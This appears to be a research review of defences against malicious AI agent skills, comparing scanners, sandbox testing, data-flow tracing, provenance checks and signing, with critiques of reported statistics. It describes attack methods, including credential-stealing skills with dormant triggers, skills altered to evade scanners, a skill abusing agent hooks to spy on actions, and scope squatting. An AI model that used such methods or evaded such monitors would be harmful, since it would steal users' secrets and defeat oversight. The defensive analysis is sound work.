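Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6%, which doesn't match their own error count. They tested the pipeline on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, divided into five folds of 60, and found an average of 0.6 false positives per fold. That makes three in total. Even if the pipeline caught every malicious skill, its precision would be

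150 / (150 + 3) = 98.0%.

Dividing 150 by 150.6 gives 99.6%, so the calculation may have used the average for one fold as if it were the total.

The choice of test skills matters more than this slip. All 150 malicious skills came from the 157 that the pipeline had confirmed. The harmless ones came from skills in which the static search had found nothing, so the test left out the credential managers and security tools that had caused most of the false alarms. Half the test skills were malicious, compared with about one in 630 in the full collection. The test produced three false positives among 150 harmless skills, or 2%. At that rate, the full collection would produce almost 2,000 false flags alongside the 157 true ones, for a precision of about 7%. The quality of the final list therefore depends heavily on the two reviewers.

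After Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills, the registries removed all of them, which the researchers treat as independent confirmation. But a registry has little to lose by removing a skill that security researchers have called malicious. Wu and colleagues later discarded 12 of the 56 skills they could still obtain because they found nothing malicious in them. The developers of those 12 might have cleaned them up in the meantime, but 12 of 56 is about 21%, much more than the 1% or 2% of false positives that a precision of 99% or 98% would suggest.

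### Dormant triggers

The same two researchers also looked for attacks that the sandbox had missed. They took a random sample of 413 from the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and sorted it into three groups:

- 93.2%, about 385 skills, had dormant triggers that the 60-second runs had not activated. Some needed a delay or a particular kind of machine, and others needed information left by an earlier session.
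- 4.9%, about 20 skills, were legitimate security tools.
- 1.9%, about 8 skills, were attacks that the sandbox had missed because they stored something in one session and used it in a later one.

If the last group is typical, the researchers missed about 78 attacks of that kind among all the candidates. Counting only those misses, they found 157 of about 235 malicious candidates, or two thirds.

The first group is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues call these skills "dormant malware" in an appendix. If all of them were malicious, the researchers would have found less than 4% of the malicious candidates, and about 4% of the whole collection would be malicious. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The 4,130 unconfirmed candidates include 605 skills that triggered an indicator but failed review, and the researchers describe most of those 605 as harmless tools. Harmless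 tools should therefore make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed candidates, even if there were none among the skills that triggered nothing, but they made up only 4.9% of the sample.

Ordinary software also behaves differently on different machines, so a condition in the code doesn't prove malice. Treating the 93.2% as unresolved is safer. Even so, if one in ten were malicious, those would outnumber the 157 confirmed skills by more than two to one. The study also never ran the other 94,093 skills, so it could not find any attack the static patterns missed.

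### Tests designed for one skill

A longer time limit would catch some delayed attacks, but it wouldn't help with a skill that waits for a particular file. Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, try to work out what each skill might need and then supply it. They illustrate the problem with a file organiser that selects files of a common type and sends them "for review". This rule does nothing suspicious in an empty folder, but it steals the user's login details if the folder contains them.

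Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) first profiles the skill. A language model reads the skill and a static scanner's findings, then infers which of the agent's tools the skill might use, such as files, the command line, the web, memory or messages. The profile also records the skill's apparent purpose and the sensitive resources it could reach. RSA does not yet decide whether the skill is malicious.

The system then writes tasks aimed at those tools and resources. Each task contains a plausible user request and a list of what must exist before the run. For the file organiser, the request might be to tidy a folder, and the list would include a fake login file in that folder.

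RSA prepares the files, mock credentials and stored memory, and starts an OpenClaw agent with only the target skill enabled. If the skill needs a service that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, a stand-in program records the commands sent to it. If a run fails before it reaches the behaviour under test, the skill could wrongly appear harmless, so a repair step can add a missing file or extend the time limit and try again.

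Finally, a language model judges the trace, the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls, file access, network requests and errors. It must cite specific events and choose one of four verdicts: harmless, harmful and executed, harmful but blocked, or uncertain.

Lan and Xiao tested RSA and six static alternatives on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. Accuracy here is the share of the 100 skills that a method classified correctly.

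| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| Semgrep, general rules | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| Semgrep, rules adapted to skills | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% | 48% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 90% |

RSA caught 44 malicious skills and wrongly flagged four harmless ones, while the ordinary version of SkillScanner caught 35 and wrongly flagged six. The language-model version of SkillScanner caught 49, but it also flagged 45 of the 50 harmless skills, so its flags barely distinguished malicious skills from harmless ones.

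These results support RSA over fairly simple scanners. They don't show that running a skill works better than reading it closely, because the comparison didn't include BIV, Semia or MalSkills. The malicious skills were also adapted or generated from published attack research, so they may not represent what real attackers publish.

### What counts as an act

A behavioural test can depend heavily on the agent reading code, as one of RSA's own cases shows. A skill called report-brief-sync presents itself as a tool for summarising reports, but its helper script can send the agent's login profile to an outside server. In the test, the agent opened the script, recognised the danger and refused to run it, and no data left the sandbox. RSA returned the reasonable verdict "harmful but blocked", but the evidence for it came from the agent's reading of the script.

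SkillSentry, the system that caught oura-briefing deleting files, has a stricter rule. It flags a skill only if a harmful effect occurred, the skill caused it, and the advertised task didn't require it, so attempts and failed commands are not enough.

Li and colleagues establish cause by running each task four times. They use an ordinary environment and one with a decoy chosen for the suspected behaviour, and they run the task in both with and without the skill. If E₁(w) is the set of completed effects in environment w with the skill, and E₀(w) is the set without it, the skill's own contribution is

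Δ(w) = E₁(w) \ E₀(w).

Comparing Δ for the two environments shows whether the decoy triggered any new actions. For example, if an agent always reads a certain settings file when it starts, that action appears in both E₁ and E₀. The comparison removes it, so SkillSentry doesn't attribute it to the skill.

SkillSentry, which runs skills, caught 96.1% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench, a public collection, and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones. Skill Vetter, running on OpenClaw, uses a language model that only reads skills. It caught slightly more of the harmful skills but flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. On a second collection, MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter had a slightly higher F1 than SkillSentry (97.4% against 96.4%), so running skills doesn't always work better than reading them.

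When Li and colleagues removed SkillSentry's check for completed effects, its average false positive rate rose from 3.2% to 34.1%. When they kept the test runs but removed the analysis of the source, SkillSentry caught only 8% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench and 4% of those in MalSkillBench. This version had no false positives, but its tasks rarely met the conditions that would have activated an attack. A sandbox is therefore better at confirming a suspected attack than at finding one by chance.

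*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach between those of RSA and SkillSentry. Its sandbox agent skips dangerous actions and records what it refused to do. The system then gives each suspicious pattern a severity of 40, 70 or 100 and adjusts it according to the evidence. A dangerous action at the highest severity scores 100 if the sandbox recorded it happening, and 85 if the agent blocked it but the instruction is clearly present in the skill's files. If the only evidence is an unsupported remark by the agent, the score can't exceed 25.

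The scores combine as

S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (e₂ + … + eₙ) + B),

where e₁ is the highest score, e₂ to eₙ are the others and B is a bonus of up to 15 for independent evidence. One serious observation therefore outweighs a collection of minor ones. Truong-Le and colleagues chose these weights by judgement and did not test how much the results depend on them.

Their experiment on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills isolates the value of sandbox evidence better than most. The same models judged each skill first from its files alone and then with the sandbox results added. The true positive rate rose from 68% to 79%, false positives fell from 21 to 5, and F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.85. However, the judges were smaller Qwen models, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran the skills in the sandbox. The sandbox evidence included Opus's comments and refusals, so some of the improvement may have come from Opus being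 better at reading the skills.

### Following the data

A list of events may not show whether a secret was leaked, which is what an investigator most needs to know. For example, a log might show that an agent read a key and that another program later sent an encrypted file to a server, but not whether the file contained the key.

Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate to trace that connection. When anything in the sandbox opens a sensitive file, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker, such as #data7, instead of the contents. If the agent later writes #data7 in a command, the text must have come from that file. SkillDetonate also tracks values that programs calculate from the marker. To follow data between programs, it uses system calls to build a graph of processes and files. Once a process has read marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file that process writes afterwards.

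The mark follows the links in the graph, so encoding or encrypting the data doesn't remove it. But the marking is somewhat imprecise, since a process that reads a key and then writes an unrelated file will mark that file as well.

The verdict comes from applying two rules to this record. The confidentiality rule flags marked data that reaches an address outside an approved list. The integrity rule flags a skill that writes outside its permitted folders or installs software from an untrusted source. The weather tool rankaj would break the confidentiality rule as soon as it sent the marker for the AI keys to an outside address. A legitimate spending tracker would pass only if the approved list included the company that issued the key. Semia needs the same information about destinations, so running the skill doesn't remove that need.

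SkillDetonate also covers files that don't exist when a user installs a skill. It monitors

closure(s) = files delivered with s ∪ files created in s's folder during the run.

If a new file in this set appears to contain instructions, SkillDetonate gives it to the agent in the same session, as though it had come with the skill. A scanner that examined the package before installation could not have read that file.

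In tests, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of 450 malicious samples and flagged 2% of 150 harmless ones. The samples were original skills and versions altered to evade scanners. Without the markers, the false positive rate rose to 16%, because reading a sensitive file and using the network looked suspicious even when no secret passed from one to the other. Removing the step that runs newly created instructions cut detection of the samples that rely on them from 95.3% to 30%.

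SkillDetonate caught a smaller share of real malicious skills, 87.6% of 622 in their original form. Ji and colleagues started with 703 but removed the 81 whose effects they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its true positive rate would have been about 78%. Ji and colleagues also left social-engineering attacks out of the artificial test, although persuading the user to run something can be the main part of an attack, as it was in ClawHavoc.

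### Attackers who adapt

Behavioural analysis is most clearly better when attackers change a skill's appearance to get past scanners. Lan and Xiao took 20 malicious skills and altered them over several rounds while preserving the harmful behaviour. Aguara and SkillScanner caught all 20 originals, but SkillScanner caught none after the first round and Aguara caught none after the second. RSA still caught 19 or 20 in every round.

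Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern with the 622 real skills. They compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and a general agent that they asked whether each skill was malicious.

| Version of the skills | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Altered, first technique | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
| Altered, second technique | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |

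Cisco's scanner caught more of the original skills, so a registry whose attackers didn't try to hide would gain little from SkillDetonate on this measure. SkillDetonate does better once attackers adapt to the scanner. Skill Vetter has the same weakness as Cisco's scanner, with an F1 above 97% on MalSkillBench but below 30% on all four collections of altered skills that Li and colleagues used. SkillSentry averaged 93% on those collections, although its false positive rate reached 18% on one.

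In these experiments, attackers mostly adapted to tools that read skills. In Lan and Xiao's test, the attacker used the static scanners' scores to choose which altered versions went on to the next round. Ji and colleagues tuned their first technique against Cisco's scanner. Neither attacker repeatedly tested skills against the sandbox and kept the ones that escaped it. An attacker who did so would have less reason to change the wording and more reason to add a dormant trigger or make the skill behave well during tests. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every behaviour that an attacker has made conditional. RSA's 19 or 20 out of 20 is good evidence that disguising the text doesn't defeat it, but its resistance to attackers who study it is largely untested.

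### What silence in a sandbox is worth

Critics of sandboxes are right that a run without an alarm can't prove a skill harmless, but the run can still be evidence, depending on how likely the test was to activate an attack.

Let p be the prevalence of malicious skills, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The chance that an unflagged skill is malicious is

(1 − t)p / ((1 − t)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

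If 1% of skills are malicious, a skill that passes SkillSentry has about a 0.04% chance of being malicious, based on the rates SkillSentry achieved on SkillTrustBench. For the version that ran skills without first analysing their source, the chance is 0.92%, so passing that test is almost no evidence that a skill is safe. Even the 0.04% figure assumes that attackers behave like those in the test collection.

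The agent can also prevent an attack from appearing. Ji and colleagues found that SkillDetonate missed attacks in the real skills most often because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. A more cautious agent protects its user better but gives the sandbox less to observe. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions, as malware analysts sometimes force a program through all its paths. Other attacks didn't appear because they needed a live server, an account or an API key that the sandbox didn't have.

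Several developers answer the objection by not counting an incomplete test as a pass. SkillSentry returns "unresolved" when it can't test a suspected behaviour. When all the tests finish and find nothing, it returns "no verified violation", which is a narrower claim than "safe". RSA returns "uncertain" for incomplete or ambiguous traces. Truong-Le and colleagues state that a skill can't be called harmless just because no malicious action was observed, and Zhao and colleagues use test runs only to support manual review.

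Reporting an inconclusive verdict is more honest, but a registry still has to decide what to do with the skill. If it publishes every unresolved skill, an attacker only needs to make the test inconclusive. If it blocks them all, it will shut out legitimate skills that need a paid account or unusual equipment. There could be many unresolved skills. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 3,525 of the 4,287 candidates triggered no runtime indicator, and the sample of 413 suggests that the sandbox had not really tested most of them. The published scores for SkillSentry and RSA count skills only as flagged or unflagged, so they don't show how often either system would fail to reach a verdict.

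### Watching on the user's own machine

An attacker gains nothing from a dormant attack until it runs on a victim's machine, so monitoring a skill in ordinary use can catch behaviour that no test triggered. Monitoring doesn't need invented requests or simulated accounts, and it continues for as long as the user keeps the skill.

Running a skill on a user's machine puts real data at risk. In a sandbox, a theft can finish and be found in the log afterwards, but a monitor on a user's machine has to stop the transfer before the data leaves. It must also decide quickly, and every false alarm interrupts the user's work.

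Some of the best sandbox techniques don't transfer easily to live monitoring. SkillDetonate replaces secrets with markers, but a legitimate skill needs the real key to do its job. SkillSentry compares runs with and without the skill, but a live monitor can't repeat actions such as sending a user's email just to make that comparison. Decoy files should still work, since legitimate tasks rarely need them. A monitor could also enforce simpler rules, such as blocking any transfer of credentials to an unapproved address.

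Lan and Xiao mention two systems that analyse what an agent does as it runs. TraceAegis divides an agent's trace into structured units and checks them against rules for expected behaviour. MindGuard maps how different inputs influenced the agent's decisions, to detect when a poisoned tool description has affected which tools the agent chose. Both look for anomalies in agents generally and were not designed to identify malicious skills. RSA, SkillSentry and SkillDetonate achieved their detection rates in sandboxes, so those rates are weak evidence of how well monitoring would protect people in everyday use.

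A monitor also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has hooks that can run a program before or after every tool call, so they are a natural place for a security check. Liu and colleagues found a malicious skill that used these hooks to observe the agent's actions and send the results to an outside server. A monitor is harder to subvert if it works below the agent, as SkillDetonate does when it collects system calls, and if the skills it watches have no permission to change it.

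## The case for tracing where a skill came from

Reading or running a skill helps judge only that skill. Supporters of provenance analysis point out that a confirmed attack also makes everything else from the same origin suspect. Attackers reuse accounts, servers and templates, so one finding about an origin can be enough to judge many skills at once. An attacker can reword a skill in minutes to get past a scanner, but the new version still comes from some account and usually sends stolen data to some server.

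The published counts fit this argument. Liu and colleagues traced 85 of their 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1%) to a single actor. Two publishers posted about 550 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. An investigator who had confirmed one malicious skill from each of those publishers would have had good reason to examine all their other skills.

These counts may overstate how concentrated the attackers are. A scanner that recognises one copy of a template will probably recognise the rest, but it is more likely to miss an attacker who publishes a single unusual skill. Attackers could also stop reusing accounts. During ClawHavoc, ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account, so spreading the same skills over many accounts would have taken little effort. Someone also has to confirm the first malicious skill by other means before its origin can be used as evidence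 against other skills.

ClawHub already uses origins in this way. OpenClaw automatically bans publishers whose skills VirusTotal flags as known malware. ClawScan, the registry's own language-model reviewer, uses a skill's provenance and moderation history along with the results of three scanners. Some kinds of provenance evidence deserve more weight than others.

### Accounts, names and repositories

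A registry identifies a publisher by their account. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub checks that the publisher's access token is valid for the chosen owner before it accepts a skill. This establishes that somebody with a valid token published the skill, but not who that person is or whether they stole the token. Holzbauer and colleagues found that Skills.sh doesn't authenticate publishers at all.

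A namespace is the part of a name that indicates an owner, such as @openclaw in @openclaw/dronzer. ClawHub rejects a plugin package (a different kind of add-on from a skill) if its namespace doesn't match the account publishing it. A match shows that the publisher controls that name on ClawHub, but not that an account named after a company belongs to that company, so OpenClaw's staff settle disputes by asking for public proof. ClawHub also stops authors from giving their own skills topic labels such as "official", "trusted" or "verified".

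The source repository is where the author develops the skill. A publisher can enter the address of any well-known project, so a link to the repository is reliable only if someone has checked it. ClawHub now issues a Skill Card with every skill, which lists its publisher and origin, and OpenClaw states that the registry verifies these details itself. Even a correct link establishes only where the files came from, since the person who wrote a malicious skill may also own its repository.

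### Hashes, versions and copies

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different value, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. If a skill's hash matches a recorded hash, the user has exactly the recorded version, but the match doesn't show that the recorded version was safe.

Pinning uses this property to install one exact version and refuse any other. OpenClaw's *CLI*, the manual for ClawHub's command-line tool, describes a looser form. The "pin" command freezes an installed skill so that updates and even forced reinstallations do not change it. For unpinned skills, the tool computes a fingerprint of the local files before each update and stops if they match no published version. The manual also says the tool checks the SHA-256 hash of every plugin package a user downloads with it, but the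 steps for installing a skill include no such check. A user can therefore freeze an installed skill without confirming that the right files arrived.

A version history shows when each release appeared and, if the registry keeps the files, what changed. But ClawHub lets owners permanently delete any version except the latest, so a clean public history there doesn't prove that every earlier release was clean.

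Similar skills can connect accounts that have no visible link. Identical hashes reveal exact copies, and shared passages, scripts or server addresses can reveal altered ones. But copying is normal in these registries. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from their four sources, and only 238,180 were distinct. ClawHub publishes every skill under a licence that lets anyone reuse it without credit. Similarity suggests a common origin, but it doesn't show which skill came first or whether the copier meant harm. A close match to a confirmed malicious skill is a reason to investigate. A skill that closely resembles a popular harmless one may be an ordinary adaptation or an attack in disguise.

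### Signatures and attestations

To sign a skill, a publisher computes hashes of its files and signs them with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those exact files. The author of rankaj, the weather tool that stole AI keys, could have given it a valid signature.

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a package was built, including the build system and the source code used. It is most useful for software whose published form differs from its source code, because users can't easily compare the two. Most skills outside ClawHub have no scripts and nothing to compile, so the published folder is usually the source itself. For those skills, the useful part of an attestation is the repository and the commit, which is the exact saved state of the files. A user can download that commit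 and compare it with the published folder.

Neither a signature nor a build attestation establishes how a skill will behave. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, therefore proposes adding a signed verification level. A skill has the form

Skill = (M, content, σ),

where M is a manifest of facts about the skill, the content is SKILL.md and its supporting files, and σ is a signature over both. The manifest lists the capabilities that the skill needs and gives one of four levels. The level determines when the agent's runtime, the program that carries out its tool calls, must stop and ask a person.

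| Level | What the signer attests | When the runtime asks for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about behaviour | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has found that the skill's effects stay within its listed capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed an adversarial test | As for "declared", with a continuing check of the log |
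| Formal | A program has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

A skill passes the test only if its observable effects match the approved actions in the log one for one. An unlogged effect or a logged action with no effect fails the test. Metere describes the "formal" level as an aspiration.

When the runtime starts, it makes seven checks on each skill:

1. The manifest has all the required fields and no unknown ones.
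2. The signer is on the user's list of trusted signers.
3. The signature matches the manifest and the content.
4. The signer has permission to sign skills with this security classification.
5. The user has clearance for that classification.
6. The signer has authority to attest the stated verification level.
7. The runtime can register the listed capabilities with the gate that controls tool calls.

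A failure at any step stops the skill from loading. Once a skill has loaded, the agent can't edit it or raise its level during the session. The runtime also rejects an old signed version if it has already seen a newer one, so an attacker can't reintroduce a release that the author has since fixed.

This makes an attested level more informative than a plain signature, but it still depends on the reviewer's judgment. At the "declared" level, Metere relies on the signer's professional reputation. The listed capabilities can include the specific host a skill contacts and the specific files it reads, so a reviewer of rankaj would see an AI key file and an unfamiliar server on the same list. But the level attests only that the skill stays within its list, so someone still has to object that a weather tool doesn't need the key.

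### Publishing and installing a signed skill

NVIDIA signs the skills that its product teams release. The author first writes the skill with a narrow purpose and explicit permissions. The team then runs SkillSpector, NVIDIA's skill scanner, on the skill's whole folder and either fixes each serious finding or records why it accepts the risk. Next, the team completes a skill card listing the skill's owner, licence, intended use and known risks.

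The team signs the folder only after that. In NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers everything in the folder except the signature file itself, because instructions, scripts and reference documents can all affect the agent. The signature uses the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which can cover a whole directory tree. The signature file, skill.oms.sig, goes in the top level of the folder.

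To check the skill, a user needs its folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's root certificate, which is the starting point for deciding which keys to trust. A compatible verifier such as model-signing can then check the folder against the signature, and the signature against the certificate, with one command.

The signature check fails if a file has changed since the skill was signed. In strict mode, it should also fail if someone has added a file. Users can tell the verifier to ignore unsigned additions, but NVIDIA recommends strict checking for production releases. It also advises users to read the skill card and scan report before enabling the skill, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the skill is safe.

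The procedure has a weak point because NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same GitHub repository that distributes its skills. An attacker who gained control of that repository could replace both the skills and the certificate. The check would then pass for a first-time user, though it would fail for anyone using an earlier copy of the certificate.

According to OpenClaw's manual, ClawHub's installer writes a small origin record inside each skill's folder. That record isn't part of the signed release, so a strict check of the installed folder would presumably fail even if nobody had tampered with the skill. Checking the files before installation would avoid this, though NVIDIA advises checking the final installed directory.

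### How far registries have adopted signing

Signing was still a proposal for ClawHub in mid-2026, and the registry doesn't appear to have adopted it for skills since. OpenClaw documents an access token, checks on the files and metadata, and a security scan that must finish before a skill appears publicly, but none of these steps requires the author's signature. The Skill Card gives users some of the same information, but they rely on ClawHub for both the skill and the statement about its origin. An author's signature would let a user who already trusted the author's key detect a change made by the registry itself.

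ClawHub has gone further with plugin packages by letting their publishers use trusted publishing, in which GitHub issues a short-lived identity token to an approved release process. ClawHub checks that the token matches the repository and workflow file that the publisher registered. Publishers therefore don't need to store a permanent ClawHub password in the repository, where a thief could steal it. In July 2026, OpenClaw described the feature as "package-only for now", and skill publishing still used a stored token.

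NVIDIA's *What Are Agent Skills?* lists Skills.sh, ClawHub, GitHub and Hugging Face among the places where people can find skills. Skills.sh has no publisher accounts to which it could attach signing keys, but an author can still include a signature in the repository. A third-party tool called skillledger can package a skill, sign it and add a build attestation. These measures help users who know which publisher to expect and verify the signature. They don't protect someone who installs an unsigned skill from a stranger, which is still the normal way to use an open registry.

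*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a research tool that produces a lockfile, which records the exact versions a user has accepted. The lockfile has fields for attestations, but Bhardwaj also leaves signing to a later version.

### Judging a skill by its repository

Even without signatures, the project around a skill can help explain what a scanner has found. A command that restarts a server looks alarming in a SKILL.md read on its own, but less so in the repository of a server-management program. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether such context could clear skills that scanners had flagged.

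The researchers began with skills that Cisco's scanner rated as high or critical risk and that an analyser based on GPT-5.3 scored above 3. This produced 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository, since the same skill can appear in several places. They excluded skills from ClawHub, which had no GitHub repository to examine, and skills at the top level of a repository, which had no separate project to compare them with. From the rest they drew 3,000 pairs at random, and they could copy the repository for 2,887.

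A language model then compared each skill with its repository. It considered whether they covered the same subject, whether their code was similar, whether the README file supported the skill's purpose and whether the repository itself looked malicious. To limit costs, it read at most 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. The researchers calculated a separate metadata score from the repository's size, age, activity, popularity and reported issues. The two scores combine as

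context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score.

The average codebase score was 65.1 and the average metadata score was 42.9, for a context score of about 58.5. Only 121 pairs (4.2%) scored below 40, a level the researchers interpret as weak support from the repository.

In the headline result, 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a pair as suspicious if the skill fitted its repository, the repository itself looked suspicious, and it wasn't a security tool. A skill that didn't fit its repository could therefore be left out of the count, even though context should help reveal such mismatches. The 15 pairs were also not the ones with the lowest scores. Adding every pair with a score below 40 would raise the suspicious share to as much as 4.7%, which would still be a large reduction but is about nine times the headline figure.

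The researchers also took a random sample of 20 flagged repositories to check by hand. Two had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign. This supports the view that most of the alerts were false, but the sample is small. If 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random 18 would still all be benign about one time in twenty. The sample was also unlikely to include any of the 15 suspicious pairs, so it provides almost no evidence about whether those were real attacks.

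A project can be malicious even when the skill matches its repository, because an attacker who writes a malicious skill can also write a matching README and some plausible code. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could hide the harmful part elsewhere in the repository. This is easier in a large project, because the language model reads only a small part of it.

The result is also limited because the study excludes ClawHub, where authors can publish a folder that has never been on GitHub. ClawHavoc took place on that registry, so the study gives no estimate for the best-documented group of malicious skills. If a skill has no repository, a reviewer can't use this method to tell whether the author is hiding something or just never made a public project.

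### Repositories that change hands

Repository evidence is reliable only if the same people still control the address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over. When GitHub users change their account names, old links normally redirect to the new address, but someone else may be able to register the old name and put different files there. The registry's link would look the same but lead to the newcomer's files.

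Of these skills, 77 were on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The median skill in the Skills.sh group had only 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. One of the repositories on SkillsDirectory had 159 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so an attacker who took it over could have inherited some apparent popularity. The researchers registered the vulnerable account names themselves to keep attackers from using them. They had to do this by hand and checked only repositories with at least five stars, so 121 is a minimum.

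Supporters of provenance analysis can reply that the attack defeats only evidence about location. A user who had pinned the old version by its hash would reject the replacement, and the newcomer couldn't sign it with the original author's key. A registry can also avoid the problem by hosting its own copies, as ClawHub does and as Holzbauer and colleagues recommended to the affected platforms.

A skill can still change owners when a registry hosts a copy of it. ClawHub lets owners transfer skills to other users, normally with the recipient's consent. This is useful when, for example, an author no longer has time to maintain a skill. But the new owner inherits a reputation that someone else earned, so a registry that relies on a publisher's record needs to take the transfer into account when it assesses the skill.

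### Official-looking names

Scope squatting means publishing under someone else's namespace. In June 2026, Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security described 23 such plugins on ClawHub. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, they used the registry's official @openclaw and @clawhub namespaces but belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 could run code, and some could process payments or export an agent's settings. Their false appearance of official approval was a problem whether or not the code was malicious.

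Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June. By 19 June, ClawHub had removed all 23 from its listings and created a formal dispute process, according to HEAL Security. The rule that a package's namespace must match its publisher addresses this failure directly, if the registry applies it to old packages as well as new ones. The official namespaces had not been reserved for every package already on ClawHub.

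These were plugins, so the incident isn't evidence that as many skills had misleading names. But it shows that a namespace is evidence of origin only if the registry enforces ownership. Even then, someone can choose a name that resembles a known company's, or register a company's name before the company does.

### Publishers with no history

Every honest publisher starts without a record, so a registry that treats new accounts or unpopular repositories as suspicious makes publishing harder for newcomers. Attackers can get around such checks by buying or building older accounts. Among the flagged repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues studied, 43.4% had no stars and 66.5% had no forks (linked copies). They compared these repositories with 1,500 random ones from the same mix of registries and found no distinctive difference in the metadata.

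A registry that rejected skills from repositories without stars would therefore lose a large share of ordinary skills. Metadata makes up 30% of the context score but hasn't been shown to separate malicious skills from others. The comparison doesn't prove that metadata is useless against attackers, though, because most of the flagged skills were probably harmless. The researchers found that the metadata part of the score roughly tracked their reviewers' opinions of how mature a project was, which is different from whether it is malicious.

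SkillFortify's trust score has a similar difficulty. Bhardwaj combines evidence about provenance, behaviour, the community and a skill's history. Trust multiplies along a chain of dependencies, so a skill with a score of 0.9 that relies on one with 0.8 would end up with 0.72. The score also falls if nobody maintains the skill. This makes sense for a program that needs regular security fixes, but a short set of writing instructions may need no updates for years, and its score would fall even though it had become no less safe.

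One reply is that a registry can ban a publisher for a confirmed attack without giving an unknown publisher a low score, and can check the newcomer's skills by meaning and behaviour. Metere's scheme does something similar on the user's machine. Every skill starts as unverified, whoever wrote it, and a trusted reviewer can raise its level. Newcomers then depend on finding a reviewer, and until they do, their users have to approve every irreversible action. Metere warns that people who face too many such requests start approving them without reading them.

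### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign against ordinary software packages, is the hardest case for people who rely on attestations. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries. TanStack says this took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages carried credential-stealing malware, and the campaign spread to more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript.

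According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build attestations, the attackers first used an outside contribution to run their code inside TanStack's automated systems. That code altered stored files that the real release process later reused. When the release process ran, the attackers' code took the process's temporary identity token and used it to publish the packages. The resulting attestations were genuine and correctly identified TanStack's repository, build system and release workflow, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the malware.

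Early reports and the SLSA project disagreed about how strong these attestations were. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites the security company StepSecurity as saying that they met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project says the signatures were valid but the build system met only Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted system builds the package and signs a record of what it did. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate builds, so that no build can plant files in another's cache or reach the signing credentials. The project argues that a real Level 3 system would have blocked this attack.

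That is a good reply to the claim that attestations failed altogether, but it has limits that SLSA itself acknowledges. Isolation wouldn't have corrected the unsafe setting that first let the outsider's code run, and it doesn't show that the source code isn't malicious. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared release workflow, so users trust whoever controls that workflow instead of each developer.

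Other measures could have exposed the attack or protected users from it. Both release runs that published malicious packages had failed, so an alert for packages from failed runs might have caught the problem within minutes. SLSA also recommends rebuilders, independent parties that build the same source on their own systems and compare the results. A user who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe until they chose to update.

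A trust score could have made things worse. Bhardwaj proves that in SkillFortify, extra positive evidence never lowers a skill's score. That is reasonable if the evidence is sound, but an attacker who hijacks a trusted release process can produce valid attestations. If a scoring system counts those as positive evidence, they could raise the malicious skill's score.

Agent skills could be hijacked in the same way. ClawHub's trusted publishing for plugins checks the repository and the workflow, and both would match if an attacker took over the real release process. Extending the feature to skills would still remove the risk of a stolen permanent token. Unlike TanStack's packages, most skills need no build, so anyone could compare a published folder with the commit it supposedly came from and spot a file planted during release. The comparison would miss a harmful change in the repository itself,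 and it would have missed a skill like rankaj if its author had put the same files in the repository and the published folder.

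## The case for combining the three

Reading rankaj's code would have revealed the theft even if a comparison with its repository had not. Other malicious skills are easier to catch by running them or by checking who published them. Supporters of combining the approaches argue that to escape all three, an attacker must write a convincing description, make the skill behave well in a sandbox and publish from an account with no bad history.

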